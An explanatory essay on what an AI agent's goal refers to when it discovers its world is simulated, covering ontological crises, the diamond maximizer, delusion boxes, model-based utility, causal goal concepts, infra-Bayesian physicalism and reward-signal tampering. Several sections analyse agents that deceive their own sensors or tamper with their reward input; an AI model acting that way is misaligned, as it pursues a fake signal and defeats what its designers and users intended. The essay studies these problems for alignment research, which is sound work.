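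Not every reason for staying is a bias. Someone who stays in the machine for particular friends has a goal about those individuals, and a richer life in Monaco wouldn't satisfy it. This may partly explain why the offer of millions did so little to persuade people to leave.

Weijers tried to remove both influences by asking about a stranger who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine, and he must now choose one or the other for good. Neither option is his status quo, and participants are not choosing for themselves. They were divided fairly evenly about what he should do. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018), in *Nozick's Experience Machine*, had participants choose for themselves but changed the equipment. About three in ten people accepted the machine, but slightly more than half accepted a pill with similar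 effects, which suggests that some people had refused the machine because of the tank and wires.

The experiments don't directly test Chalmers's view of simulations. A machine designed to please one person may determine in advance what that person does, and the friends in it may not be conscious. Chalmers leaves open whether anyone could live a good life in Nozick's machine, and defends only virtual worlds in which people make their own choices.

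Still, De Brigard's results illustrate that what people's words refer to can differ from what they care about. His students imagined the same past in every version, so their words referred to the same things and they had achieved the same goals. Yet the proportion who said they would stay ranged from 46 to 87 per cent, depending on what was waiting outside. An AI might have no attachment to its present situation and no fear of prison, so we can't use these percentages to predict what it would choose. If its goal were only that ten new paperclips exist, learning that it could leave the simulation might give it no reason to go.

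## What happens to a goal when the agent replaces its picture of the world?

When the workshop agent's programmers prove to it that its world is a simulation, the agent has to replace its world model with one that includes a computer and people outside it. Its utility function assigns numbers to states of the old model, and the new model may contain no matching states. The agent cannot decide whether to go on bending wire until it has numbers for the new states.

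The ontology of an agent's world model is the set of objects, states and properties the agent uses to describe the world. An agent faces an ontological crisis when it has replaced the ontology in which its designers stated its goal. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It understands temperature through the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all.

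McAllister (2026) writes in *Ontological Breakthroughs and Individuation of Phenomena in the Natural and Human Sciences* that replacing a theory with one that has a radically different ontology is a characteristic form of progress in the natural sciences. An agent that does science well will probably face the problem eventually, then. It could avoid the problem if its goal concerned only its own observations, because the set of possible observations stays the same when the theory changes. But designers usually want changes in the environment.

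### De Blanc's procedure

De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states, which the agent does not observe directly. When the agent takes an action *x*, the model moves to a new state, and a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of each new state given the previous one. The new state then produces an observation, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The old model O₀ and the new model O₁ can have different numbers of states, but they must share the same actions and observations.

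The old utility function U applies only to states of O₀. De Blanc therefore looks for a map φ that translates each state of O₁ into states of O₀, and defines the new utility function as U∘φ, which translates a state and then applies U. The map may be probabilistic. If a new state corresponds to an old state worth 1 with probability 0.7 and to an old state worth 0 with probability 0.3, the new state's utility is 0.7.

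De Blanc requires the choice of φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. If the models have exactly the same structure, φ should match them up exactly, and if their structures are nearly the same, it should come close. He also introduces a map φ⁻¹ from old states to new ones, which need not be a true inverse.

Good maps should let the agent use either model to predict what the other predicts. For example, the agent can translate a state of O₁ into O₀, use O₀ to predict the result of an action, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The answer should be close to what O₁ predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and translated states should lead to similar observations. The two maps minimize the total mismatch:

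Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. For a true distribution *p* and an approximation *q*, it is Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which de Blanc sums over all the columns of each matrix. It is zero if the distributions are identical and infinite if *q* gives zero probability to an outcome that is possible under *p*. The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in both observation terms, which makes the matrices the wrong sizes to multiply. The version above follows the conditions de Blanc states in words.

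### The corridor

De Blanc tests the procedure on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations.

His program starts with random maps and repeatedly makes small changes that reduce the mismatch. This can get stuck at a map that no small change improves, so he runs it ten times and keeps the best result. The resulting φ matches the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, the new second location to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It splits the new middle location almost evenly between the old second and third. The right end gets a utility of 1 and everywhere else gets 0, so the agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect.

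De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original state. This holds for the end locations, but the middle location comes back as itself with probability only 0.276. The error does no harm here because the goal concerns an end. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four old locations, the same map would give the new model's middle location a utility of about 0.5 and its fourth location a utility of 1.

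Colthurst (2013) objects that translated utilities can be too coarse. Suppose an agent thinks there are ten positions on a line, numbered 0 to 9, and values each at its number. It then discovers there are a hundred, numbered 0 to 99. If φ matches each old position to ten new ones, positions 50 to 59 are all worth 5, and the agent has no reason to move from 50 to 59. Colthurst thinks the agent would want utility to rise steadily along the line. A reply under his post points out that a probabilistic φ could smooth out the steps, because it can change gradually from one position to the next.

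Colthurst proposes giving the agent preferences about utility functions, for example that they should be smooth, symmetrical and simple. He thinks designers have to supply these preferences, since mathematics will not settle all of them. An agent that is cautious about risking one resource might later discover another, and its original utility function might not make it cautious about the new one.

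De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models. It does not cover continuous models, time steps of different lengths, or an agent that gets new sensors or motors. A commenter under *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, an early discussion of the paper, asks why de Blanc chose the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives different results depending on which distribution is treated as the true one. Another commenter thinks any specific algorithm is premature while so many philosophical questions remain open. More recent formal work on variables called natural latents is about when one agent can be sure that another agent's model contains a counterpart to a variable in its own.

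### The register and the clip

The following example applies de Blanc's procedure to the workshop agent, though it is not in his paper. To keep the models small, the agent wants one paperclip instead of ten.

The old model has two states, "clip" and "no clip", and the agent has two actions, bending the wire and straightening it. Bending always leads to "clip" and straightening always leads to "no clip". The camera shows which state the model is in.

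The new model has two variables. R is a register in the simulator's memory, which is 1 if the simulation contains a clip on the bench and 0 otherwise. M is 1 if a certain metal clip exists outside the simulation and 0 otherwise. Bending sets R to 1 and straightening sets it to 0. Neither action affects M, and the camera shows only R.

Suppose φ translates a state as "clip" when M is 1 and "no clip" when M is 0. If R is 1 and M is 0, the old model predicts that the camera is certain to show an empty bench, while the new model predicts that it is certain to show a clip, so the mismatch is infinite.

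If φ translates a state as "clip" whenever R is 1, the two models make the same predictions about what the camera will show and how R responds to the agent. But the old model has no information about M, so the best φ⁻¹ gives M = 0 and M = 1 a probability of one half each. The resulting mismatch is one bit for each of the four states and each of the two actions, or eight bits in total, and no other map does better.

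| R | M | Utility if "clip" means R = 1 | Utility if the clip must be in base reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

De Blanc's procedure gives the utilities in the third column, so the agent bends the wire. The surrounding-world reading implies the same choice. With the utilities in the last column, the agent has no reason to prefer either action, since neither changes M.

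Designers cannot get the last column by renaming the old state to "clip in base reality", because the procedure ignores labels. They could instead add a variable B to the old model, which is 1 if the workshop is in base reality, and give a clip on the bench a utility of 1 only if B is 1. No action changes B or M, and the camera shows neither, so the old model would then have exactly the same structure as the new one.

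Two different maps then have a mismatch of zero. One matches "the workshop is in base reality" to "the metal clip exists", and the other matches it to "the metal clip does not exist". Both matches are absurd. The agent needs R to be 1 on both maps, so it keeps bending simulated wire even though it has just learned that its workshop is not in base reality.

Colthurst also objects that the evidence for a new ontology usually indicates how to translate between it and the old one, so the agent seldom has to construct φ from structure alone. Einstein's special relativity, for instance, came with rules for combining velocities. The programmers' proof shows the agent that B is 0 in every state of the new model, and an agent that used this information would assign no value to a clip on its bench. But this remedy would require abandoning de Blanc's requirement that only structure matters.

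The procedure also doesn't depend on where the agent learned its concepts. If someone had moved the agent into the simulation yesterday, after years of work with real wire, it could have the same two models of its present situation. The procedure would again match "clip" to R, even though the agent's goal is still about metal on the origin-world reading. De Blanc's method therefore assumes something close to the surrounding-world reading and gives no independent support for it.

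### The diamond maximizer

A designer might hope to avoid these problems by defining the goal precisely enough at the start. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* considers an agent with unlimited computing power whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is the example because its amount seems easy to define as the number of carbon atoms that are each bonded to four others.

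Even so, the designers may not know what carbon atoms ultimately consist of. Even if they knew exactly what diamonds are, they might be unable to find them in the agent's model. AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter proposed, considers every program that could be generating its observations. One of these programs might contain a detailed model of the world, but no general rule exists for counting the diamonds in it.

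To make diamonds easy to find, Arbital describes a hypothetical version called AIXI-atomic. Its designers know about atoms but not nuclei, and they allow it to consider only universes made of classical atoms, in which carbon is a basic kind of thing. Its utility function can therefore count the diamond in every universe it considers. The designers then run it in our universe, where it observes the results of quantum physics experiments.

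AIXI-atomic cannot conclude that carbon atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allows this. The simplest hypothesis that fits its observations is that an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling its camera. AIXI-atomic therefore concludes that it is in a simulation and tries to maximize diamond in the universe outside. We don't know what it would do in practice, but it would have no reason to value the diamonds its designers wanted.

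AIXI-atomic in effect has a goal about base reality, although nobody intended it to and it isn't in a simulation. Arbital points out that an agent that gives no probability to universes made of quarks behaves like one that believes in them but assigns them all the same utility. Restricting what the agent can believe therefore has the same effect as restricting what it values.

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* rejects an assumption behind such designs, that an agent's utility function assigns a number to each complete physical configuration of the universe. It calls this assumption reductive utility. The alternative is to assign values to events the agent can describe, such as there being a diamond on the table. The agent would then not need a new utility function every time its theory of fundamental physics changed, but it would still have to decide which configurations of quantum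 fields count as a diamond on the table.

### Rescuing the goal

Most people would expect an agent that wants diamonds to conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons and some electrons, and to keep wanting diamonds. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* defends this response as a general rule, arguing that if something we value turns out to consist of something else, we should by default value the new thing as we valued the old one.

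The page describes a hypothetical species that wants the world to be warm, and not only to feel warm itself. Its scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some members of the species despair, concluding that heat does not exist. But the discovery shows only that heat is made up of more basic things. Anyone who concludes from it that the world contains nothing worth wanting is also making the value judgement that heat is worth having only if it is a basic feature of the universe.

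The claim "There are no real paperclips in a simulation" could contain a similar unstated judgement. If Chalmers is right about lifelong simulations, the agent has learned only that its paperclips are made of bits, and it can keep wanting them. The page suggests asking what someone would have wanted if they had always known the truth and nobody had told them to be upset about it. An agent that had always known its paperclips were made of bits would probably have seen no reason to want anything else.

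The analogy is imperfect, though, because nothing outside the particles is a better candidate for heat, whereas a metal clip outside the simulation may be exactly what the agent's designers wanted. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that such crises differ in kind. Sometimes a new model describes the same things in more detail, as when physicists discovered particles inside atoms. In other cases the level of detail stays the same but the context changes. The heat example involves only a change in detail, but discovering a simulation involves both changes, because the agent learns what its paperclips consist of and also that there is a world outside its own.

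*Rescuing the utility function* discusses cases with more than one candidate replacement. Suppose the species had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and had decided that caloric made warmth valuable. After learning that caloric doesn't exist, they could look for the nearest substitute, perhaps electricity. The page favors going back to the original feeling about warmth and attaching it to moving particles, since the belief about caloric was a mistake.

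An agent that valued its paperclips and merely assumed they were in base reality could likewise drop the assumption and keep the value. But designers who deliberately required base reality may not have made a mistake, since they may have known about simulations and wanted to exclude them. The page leaves open how much of an explicit theory to keep when the theory does not rest on a factual error.

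The argument is also meant for people who are unsure what they value. Arbital concedes that an agent with no feelings about warmth, or one that values moving particles, could be consistent and have no reason to change. Similarly, if an AI's utility function already assigns no value to simulated paperclips, the argument gives it no reason to reconsider. The argument is more useful to people deciding what utility function to write.

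Deciding how a goal carries over to a new picture of the world may involve values as well as facts. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, so a diamond maximizer that learns about neutrons has to decide whether diamonds made of carbon-14 count. Arbital compares this to asking how much we should care about chimpanzees once we know which parts of a human mind they share. Both cases require deciding whether an old category covers things its users never considered. Measuring the mismatch between two models does not show how much those things matter.

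The same discovery can also affect different goals differently. *Science-informed normativity (2022)* describes an egoist and a utilitarian, who cares about everyone's pleasure, both accepting Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree. The utilitarian's values hardly change. The egoist, who no longer believes in a single future self, may start to care somewhat about people who are partly the same person as the egoist, which could bring their values much closer together. Discovering that the world is simulated can instead move values apart. If two agents have both made paperclips for years, one wanting paperclips and the other wanting paperclips in base reality, their goals may have nothing in common after the discovery.

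An AI that is unsure could ask its programmers, but it would first have to identify them. Arbital warns that the definition of "programmer" may belong to the ontology that the agent has just replaced. An agent that has always lived in a simulation might have worked for years with simulated people it calls its programmers, while people outside the simulation wrote its code. The two groups could disagree about whether its paperclips count.

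An agent that expects to reinterpret its goal whenever its model changes might also arrange for a change that makes the goal easier to reach. Arbital proposes research on agents that treat what their goal refers to as a historical fact, which no future action can alter. A workshop agent of this kind would gain nothing by connecting its cameras to a simulation it had built, even if it knew its successor would call the simulated objects paperclips.

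### Whether there has to be a crisis

De Blanc's agent replaces one set of states with another. But an agent never does this if its designers write its prior (its initial probabilities for different hypotheses) in the same ontology as its utility function, because it then considers only hypotheses in that ontology. If none of them fits its observations well, it becomes more and more confused. If the prior is expressive enough, the agent finds a hypothesis in its original terms that explains whatever it observes. In both cases its utility function still applies, so it has no ontological crisis.

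AIXI-atomic, for example, never abandons its ontology of classical atoms and can always count diamonds, yet its designers don't get the diamonds they wanted. The objection is right that such an agent needs no procedure for translating its utility function, but the function may no longer correspond to the world as the designers intended.

A broader prior could include quantum universes and simulated workshops from the start. Suppose the workshop agent assigns a 99 per cent probability to being in base reality and 1 per cent to being in a simulation. If its utility function counts simulated paperclips, the expected utility of bending the wire is 1, assuming that bending always works. If the function counts only paperclips in base reality, the expected utility is 0.99. After the programmers prove that the workshop is simulated, the figures are 1 and 0. The agent has updated its probabilities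 without changing its utility function, but somebody had to decide in advance whether that function would count simulated paperclips.

De Blanc suggests something similar for practical use. Before turning the agent on, the programmers would specify a utility function for one model and use a procedure to translate it to all the others. He also considers replacing the separate models with one large model. The programmers would give utilities for only some of its states, and the agent would have to generalize to the rest. In the workshop, they might give utilities only for states without a simulation. The agent would then have to generalize from metal clips to registers, the same problem it would otherwise have faced on the day of the proof.

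A commenter under Arbital's page doubts that designers would ever write a goal in terms of a fixed ontology. An AI would have to learn from its observations what "programmer" means, and the commenter expects that the same process could work out what the word refers to under a new theory of physics. The AI's beliefs about the word's meaning would change along with its other beliefs. On this view, the crisis arises only because the diamond example is so simple that people are tempted to specify a model of the world by hand.

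This seems plausible for new physics, where one candidate usually stands out. Physicists learned that atoms have nuclei without coming to doubt which things were diamonds. But when an agent discovers that its world is simulated, it might conclude from how it learned the word "paperclip" that the word refers to the register, because the register caused the observations it learned from, or to the metal clip, because the people who wrote the word meant metal. The agent could know everything about both and still need a rule for choosing between them.

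## Can a goal be defined over the world and not over observations?

Whether the workshop agent counts the register or the metal clip depends on what its utility function takes as input. The input could be the agent's observations, the states of its inferred model, the causes of its observations, or the computations the universe runs. Observations are the easiest to use because the agent always has them.

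### Utility over observations

AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. If *h* is its history of actions and observations up to step *t*, and *r*ₜ is the latest reward, its utility function is

u(h) = rₜ

A reward-maximizing agent chooses the action with the highest expected sum of future rewards. Suppose an agent in a workshop works this way, and its camera's software sends a reward of 1 whenever it detects ten new paperclips. The agent can get the same reward from a simulated camera, or from a real camera with a photograph of paperclips taped over the lens.

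In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau considered what four agents of this general type would do with a delusion box if they could choose how it altered their observations. Each action therefore has two parts, a program for the box and an ordinary action for the environment. At first the box passes every observation on unchanged.

| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? |
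|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its latest observation | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet its goal, the sooner the better | Yes, if this is faster than reaching the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible | Not consistently |

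Suppose the reinforcement-learning agent gives probability P to the box existing and expects an average reward of r̄ if it doesn't use the box. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step, because the reward is 1 if the box exists. Not using it gives at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get a reward of 1 at every step in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once P is greater than 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.5, it uses the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists, and it can become surer by exploring.

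The goal-seeking agent needs even less confidence, because its utility for success halves with every step of delay. If bending the wire takes ten steps and faking the observations takes two, it uses the box once P is greater than 2²⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 256.

The knowledge-seeking agent's utility also depends only on its history, but it learns nothing about the environment by reading a sequence it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. So a utility function over observations doesn't always lead an agent to deceive itself. But this agent seeks only knowledge, so it wouldn't serve someone who wants paperclips.

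### Utility over the agent's model

Bill Hibbard replied to Ring and Orseau in *Model-based Utility Functions*. His agent first looks for the program *q* that best explains its history, giving shorter programs a higher prior probability. This program has internal states that the agent does not observe, and the agent computes its utility from them:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Here *z* is a possible history of the program's internal states. For example, u_q could be 1 when ten new paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. If the probability that they exist is 80 per cent under the model, the agent's utility is 0.8.

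In Hibbard's first example, the environment has three on-off variables, and the agent's two sensors show only two of them. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its action matches the third variable. The variables usually follow a fixed cycle, but at each step there is a 1 per cent chance that one of them takes the wrong value. The agent can also overwrite both sensor readings, which gives it a simple delusion box.

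If the agent overwrites its sensors, it can't see when the cycle has gone wrong. Its guesses about the hidden variable get worse, and its expected utility falls towards 0.5, the same as for random guessing. The agent predicts this using its model, so it doesn't overwrite the sensors. In a second example, the agent has to predict a variable that it does observe. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then changes to a random value, so the agent is certain to be right on three of every four steps and has an even chance on the other. Its expected utility is 0.875 if it keeps observing the variable and 0.5 if it doesn't.

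Hibbard acknowledges that these two examples are not a general proof. They also depend on the environment being partly random. In a deterministic environment, an agent that had learned an accurate model would gain nothing from further observation, so it would have no reason either to avoid the box or to use it.

The agent also needs an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a page on Hibbard's website, gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair. Likewise, if a forged camera feed fools the workshop agent, its model contains ten paperclips and its utility is 1. Others can still deceive this kind of agent, even though it has no incentive to deceive itself.

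The most important assumption for simulations is about how designers pick out the right part of the agent's model. They can't name a variable in advance, because the agent hasn't learned the model yet. Hibbard has them write a specification, such as a text description or a set of pictures, which the agent later matches to something in its model. In his first example, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", and exactly one variable fits. A specification of "paperclip" might fit both a register in a simulator's memory and a metal clip outside, and the formula doesn't determine which to use.

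The problem may not arise until the agent suspects a simulation. A program that describes only the workshop is usually shorter than one that also describes an outer computer running it, and both predict the same observations. Hibbard's agent keeps only the most probable program, so its model probably contains no outer computer, and simulated paperclips count. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* makes explicit that the utility function still depends only on the agent's history, so two agents with identical histories get the same utility, even if one is in base reality and the other in a simulation.

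### Utility over the causes of observations

Instead of describing a paperclip, designers could show the agent examples and tell it that the goal concerns whatever is causing what it sees. Yudkowsky calls the result a causal goal concept. In his strawberry example, the teacher means that "a certain proximal cause" of the webcam data is a strawberry. If the agent's causal model contains variables X₁, X₂ and so on that lead to its observations, the utility function could have the form

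u = f(Xₖ)

where Xₖ is the variable the designers mean. The agent can only estimate Xₖ from its model, so in practice it may behave much like Hibbard's. But if a forged feed fools it, it is mistaken about its utility, whereas Hibbard's agent really does have a utility of 1.

Yudkowsky describes a small version of the problem that he still considers difficult. Someone would have to exhibit an algorithm with five features:

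- It has a causal model of its environment.
- It can learn concepts at any level of that model, including the level of sense data.
- It can learn a goal concept and pursue it.
- It could potentially fool its own senses or make fake versions of objects.
- It pursues only the version of the goal that concerns causes, even when it could fool itself.

The fourth feature is there to make the test informative. If an agent can't fake a strawberry, it may have to obtain a real one whether it wants strawberries or only pictures of them, and its behaviour won't show which it wants.

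Yudkowsky does not specify which cause is meant. Suppose the workshop agent in a lifelong simulation sees a paperclip. The pixel values it observes depend on the state of the simulated camera, the light that reached the camera, the paperclip, the program that computes all of these, and the machine that runs the program. The paperclip may be a structure that the program maintains, so these causes may not all be separate events in a sequence. But each could still be called the cause of the observation.

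The word "proximal" isn't enough to pick out the right cause, because the nearest cause is the camera. An agent that wanted the camera to be in a certain state could tape a photograph over the lens. The most distant cause would be no better, since in an unsimulated workshop it might be the power station that supplies the lamp, or something much earlier.

### A condition that selects the object

An experiment that the agent can perform in Hibbard's second example suggests a way to choose. The agent can overwrite its sensor for a step or two and then stop, and the reading always returns to the value it had before. Since the sensor did not store that value, something behind the sensor must have.

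We could extend this to a two-part condition. The variable should stay the same when the agent changes only its point of view, while helping predict what the agent sees from each position. It should also change when the agent acts on the object in the way its goal requires. The table applies both parts to the simulated workshop.

| Candidate cause | Stays the same when the camera moves | Changes when the agent bends the wire |
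|---|---|---|
| State of the simulated camera | No | Yes |
| Simulated light | No, the light reaching the camera differs | Yes |
| Shape of the simulated wire | Yes | Yes |
| Code of the program | Yes | No |
| Design of the machine | Yes | No |

Only the shape of the wire passes both tests. The memory cells storing the shape fail because the machine may copy the data to other cells while the agent does nothing and the paperclip stays on the bench. The condition therefore favours the stored structure over the particular cells that hold it.

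The second part must apply only to what the goal asks the agent to change. The hospital agent can't change its patient's date of birth, but that date is as much a fact about the patient as her temperature.

A faked camera feed is a good test of the condition, which would be useless if it accepted the fake. Suppose a technician plays the workshop agent a recording of ten paperclips on a bench. The picture doesn't change when the agent turns its camera to the left or bends another wire, so under the condition there are no paperclips behind the picture.

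A more skilful technician might use software that draws ten paperclips over the real view and redraws them in perspective as the camera moves. The drawn paperclips would pass the first part of the test if the agent had only a camera. But if the agent also has a gripper and reaches for one, the gripper closes on nothing, and the scale under the bench shows no extra weight. So the condition has to cover all of the agent's sensors and actions together. An agent with a single camera and no way of touching anything might be unable to apply the condition.

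The technician could also fake the gripper and the scale, and have the software track each paperclip even when the agent is looking elsewhere. The technician would then have written a simulation of the bench, and the condition would select the simulated paperclips. The condition correctly distinguishes a faked feed from a simulation, but it can't distinguish a simulation from base reality, because the objects in both satisfy it.

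The condition therefore fits the surrounding-world reading. For the origin-world reading, designers would have to add that the goal concerns the kind of thing that caused the observations the agent learned from. Yudkowsky's wording suggests the origin-world reading, since the teacher refers to the causes of "this sensory data", meaning the examples. The wording does not settle whether training would produce a concept tied to those examples.

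### Utility over computations

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) proposes that value belongs to the computations that physical processes carry out, not to physical states. The paper starts from a problem with agents like AIXI, which state their hypotheses from their own point of view. Physics describes fields and particles, not pixel values, so to predict what its camera will show, such an agent has to add bridge rules that translate physical states into observations. These rules may be more complex than the laws of physics.

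In an interview with Daniel Filan (2022), *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy described an AI whose camera is covered with a towel, so that every pixel goes black. The AI might take seriously the hypothesis that a constant of nature changes whenever all its pixels are black. "All pixels are black" is a very short description for the AI, so the hypothesis is hardly more complex than ordinary physics. A physicist would find the hypothesis absurd, because there is nothing special about a camera under a towel.

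Bridge rules could also mislead an agent about whether it is in a simulation. Kosoy and Appel imagine an agent in another universe that simulates the surroundings of an AI called Kappa. The simulator designs the simulation so that its bridge rules are simpler than those for Kappa's real world. This might make the simulation hypothesis shorter, even though including an outer computer usually makes a hypothesis longer. Kappa then becomes confident that it is in the simulation, and the simulator can exploit this to make Kappa take some irreversible step.

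Their own agent describes the universe without giving any observer a special place, then searches it for places where its own source code is running. It expects to observe whatever inputs the code receives there. Its preferences take the form of a loss function, for which lower numbers are better:

L(y, α)

Here *y* assigns an output to every program the agent considers, and α is the set of such assignments compatible with what the physical world reveals about the programs. If every assignment in α gives a program the same output, the universe is running that program.

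For example, suppose a lamp is red with probability 0.9 if a program's output is 0, and with probability 0.2 if its output is 1. The difference between the two probabilities is 0.7. For an agent that is completely uncertain about the output, a result of Kosoy and Appel's implies that the probability that the universe is not running the program is at most 0.3. If the lamp behaved the same way whatever the output, it would give no evidence that the program was running.

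The inputs to L do not change when the agent adopts a new theory of physics, which is meant to avoid ontological crises. Designers still have to say which computations matter. For an agent that wants diamonds, Kosoy and Appel suggest the computations that simulate the physics used to define "diamond", which could be classical physics or quantum mechanics. The classical and quantum definitions might agree in our universe but disagree in others, as with water on Twin Earth. Kosoy and Appel regard the choice between them as a matter of definition.

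A history that contains diamonds then counts as real if the universe runs the computation that simulates it. Carbon arranged as diamond can run this computation, but so can a computer. On this approach, the workshop agent could make paperclips by writing a program that simulates the relevant physics in full. A program that stored only ten positions and a picture would not be enough.

The next table shows when the utility function in each of the four approaches gives full value to ten apparent paperclips, using the condition above to choose among causes.

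| Utility over | Lifelong simulation | Moved in after learning its concepts | Simulation the agent built | Faked camera feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it connects its sensors to the simulation | Yes |
| States of the agent's model | Yes, if the specification matches the simulated objects | Yes, until it discovers the move; then it depends on the specification | No, if the specification matches only metal | Only if the feed fools the agent |
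| Causes of observations | Yes | Yes for the causes of its present observations, no for the causes of its training examples | No for the causes of its training examples; arguably yes for present causes if it connects its sensors for good | No |
| Computations | Yes, if the simulation computes the relevant physics | The same | The same | No |

Only the last approach lets the agent succeed by building a simulation that it never connects to its sensors. When the universe runs several relevant histories, Kosoy and Appel's construction takes the loss from the best of them. If the hospital agent used this construction, it might leave the real patient ill and run a detailed simulation in which she recovers. Kosoy and Appel mention, while discussing another problem, that a loss function could count only copies in "baseline reality". A designer who wanted to protect the patient would need some restriction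 of this kind.

A goal over computations does not have to concern the world. Kosoy and Appel also describe a selfish agent that cares only about its own history of observations. For this agent, the relevant computation is its own source code running on that history, so a faked sensor would satisfy it as easily as it satisfies AIXI.

The original theory also requires monotonicity, which means that the agent's loss can't increase if the universe runs more computations. The destruction of everything is then always the worst outcome, and an additional world can never make things worse, however much suffering it contains. Kosoy and Appel find this odd, since people can easily imagine worlds worse than nothing. The requirement would prevent a designer from telling the hospital agent that a simulated patient in pain counts against its plan. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the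 requirement with new definitions.

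## What does a goal refer to in a world model learned from data?

To give an agent a goal about the causes of its observations, designers have to find those causes in its world model. The causes appear there as latent variables, which are quantities the agent infers rather than observes. In a model learned from data, nobody has labelled these variables, and there may be none that matches what the designers mean by, for example, "paperclip".

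### The pointers problem

The AI researcher John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that people's goals are about latent variables too. Our senses give us light and sound, from which we infer trees, cars and other people's happiness. Someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, even if they never find out.

Wentworth also imagines someone who wants ghosts to be happy. This person's model contains a variable for the happiness of ghosts, and the person can estimate its value. But if there are no ghosts, an AI trying to help has nothing to make happy. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or which variables in another model, correspond to the latent variables in someone's model, and what "correspond" means.

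An AI that uses the person's own model of the world will inherit that model's mistakes. If the AI uses a better model, the variables that the person cares about may not exist in it. Studying the person's choices is of limited help, because choices depend on what people believe about these variables. We also cannot learn from someone's choices how much they value the happiness of strangers whom those choices never affect. Choices are also unlikely to show whether the person cares about simulation, because a person who asks for ten paperclips has probably never made a choice that depended on whether the world was simulated.

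Wentworth thinks that some variables in a learned world model correspond to things in the world. Trees, for example, share a pattern, so examining one tells you something about the others, and even an alien with a very different model could notice this. A faithful simulation would contain the same pattern, so if an agent had always lived in the simulation, its variable for trees would also correspond to something.

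### Hypotheses that fit the same rewards

Designers often try to convey a goal through reward. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne showed in 2022 why this may fail, using an example they retell in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. A magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent's past rewards have always equalled both the number on the box and the number the camera saw.

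Reward depends on the box under the world-state hypothesis and on what the camera sees under the signal hypothesis. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It will then receive the number on the paper as its reward, which refutes the world-state hypothesis.

The ordinary data also fit a third hypothesis, that reward depends on the state of the world, but only if that world is base reality. If somebody builds a simulated workshop and copies the camera software that rewards the workshop agent for detecting ten paperclips, the hypotheses make the following predictions.

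| Situation | Actual reward | World-state hypothesis | Signal hypothesis | Base-reality hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten paperclips on a bench in base reality | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A photograph of ten paperclips over the lens | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ten simulated paperclips on a simulated bench | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the agent knows which situation it is in, a reward in the third row counts against the base-reality hypothesis, so training in an acknowledged simulation can penalize that hypothesis.

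Training in a simulation that the agent doesn't recognize has a much weaker effect. Suppose, leaving the signal hypothesis aside, that the agent assigns a probability of 1 per cent to being in a simulation and, independently, 50 per cent to the base-reality hypothesis. It expects no reward only if both are true, which has a probability of 0.5 per cent. The first reward rules this out, lowering the probability of the base-reality hypothesis from 50 to about 49.7 per cent and the probability of a simulation from 1 to about 0.5 per cent. Later rewards change neither number. An agent that was already certain of the base-reality hypothesis would take its first reward as proof that it was in base reality.

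Designers could try to favour the base-reality hypothesis by withholding reward in the simulations they run. Cohen discusses a similar remedy for the signal hypothesis in Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A host suggests showing the agent the piece of paper during training and telling it that the resulting reward is wrong, perhaps by pressing a button. Cohen replies that a modified signal hypothesis would still fit, in which reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. He allows that enough such complications might lead an agent to ignore the signal hypothesis.

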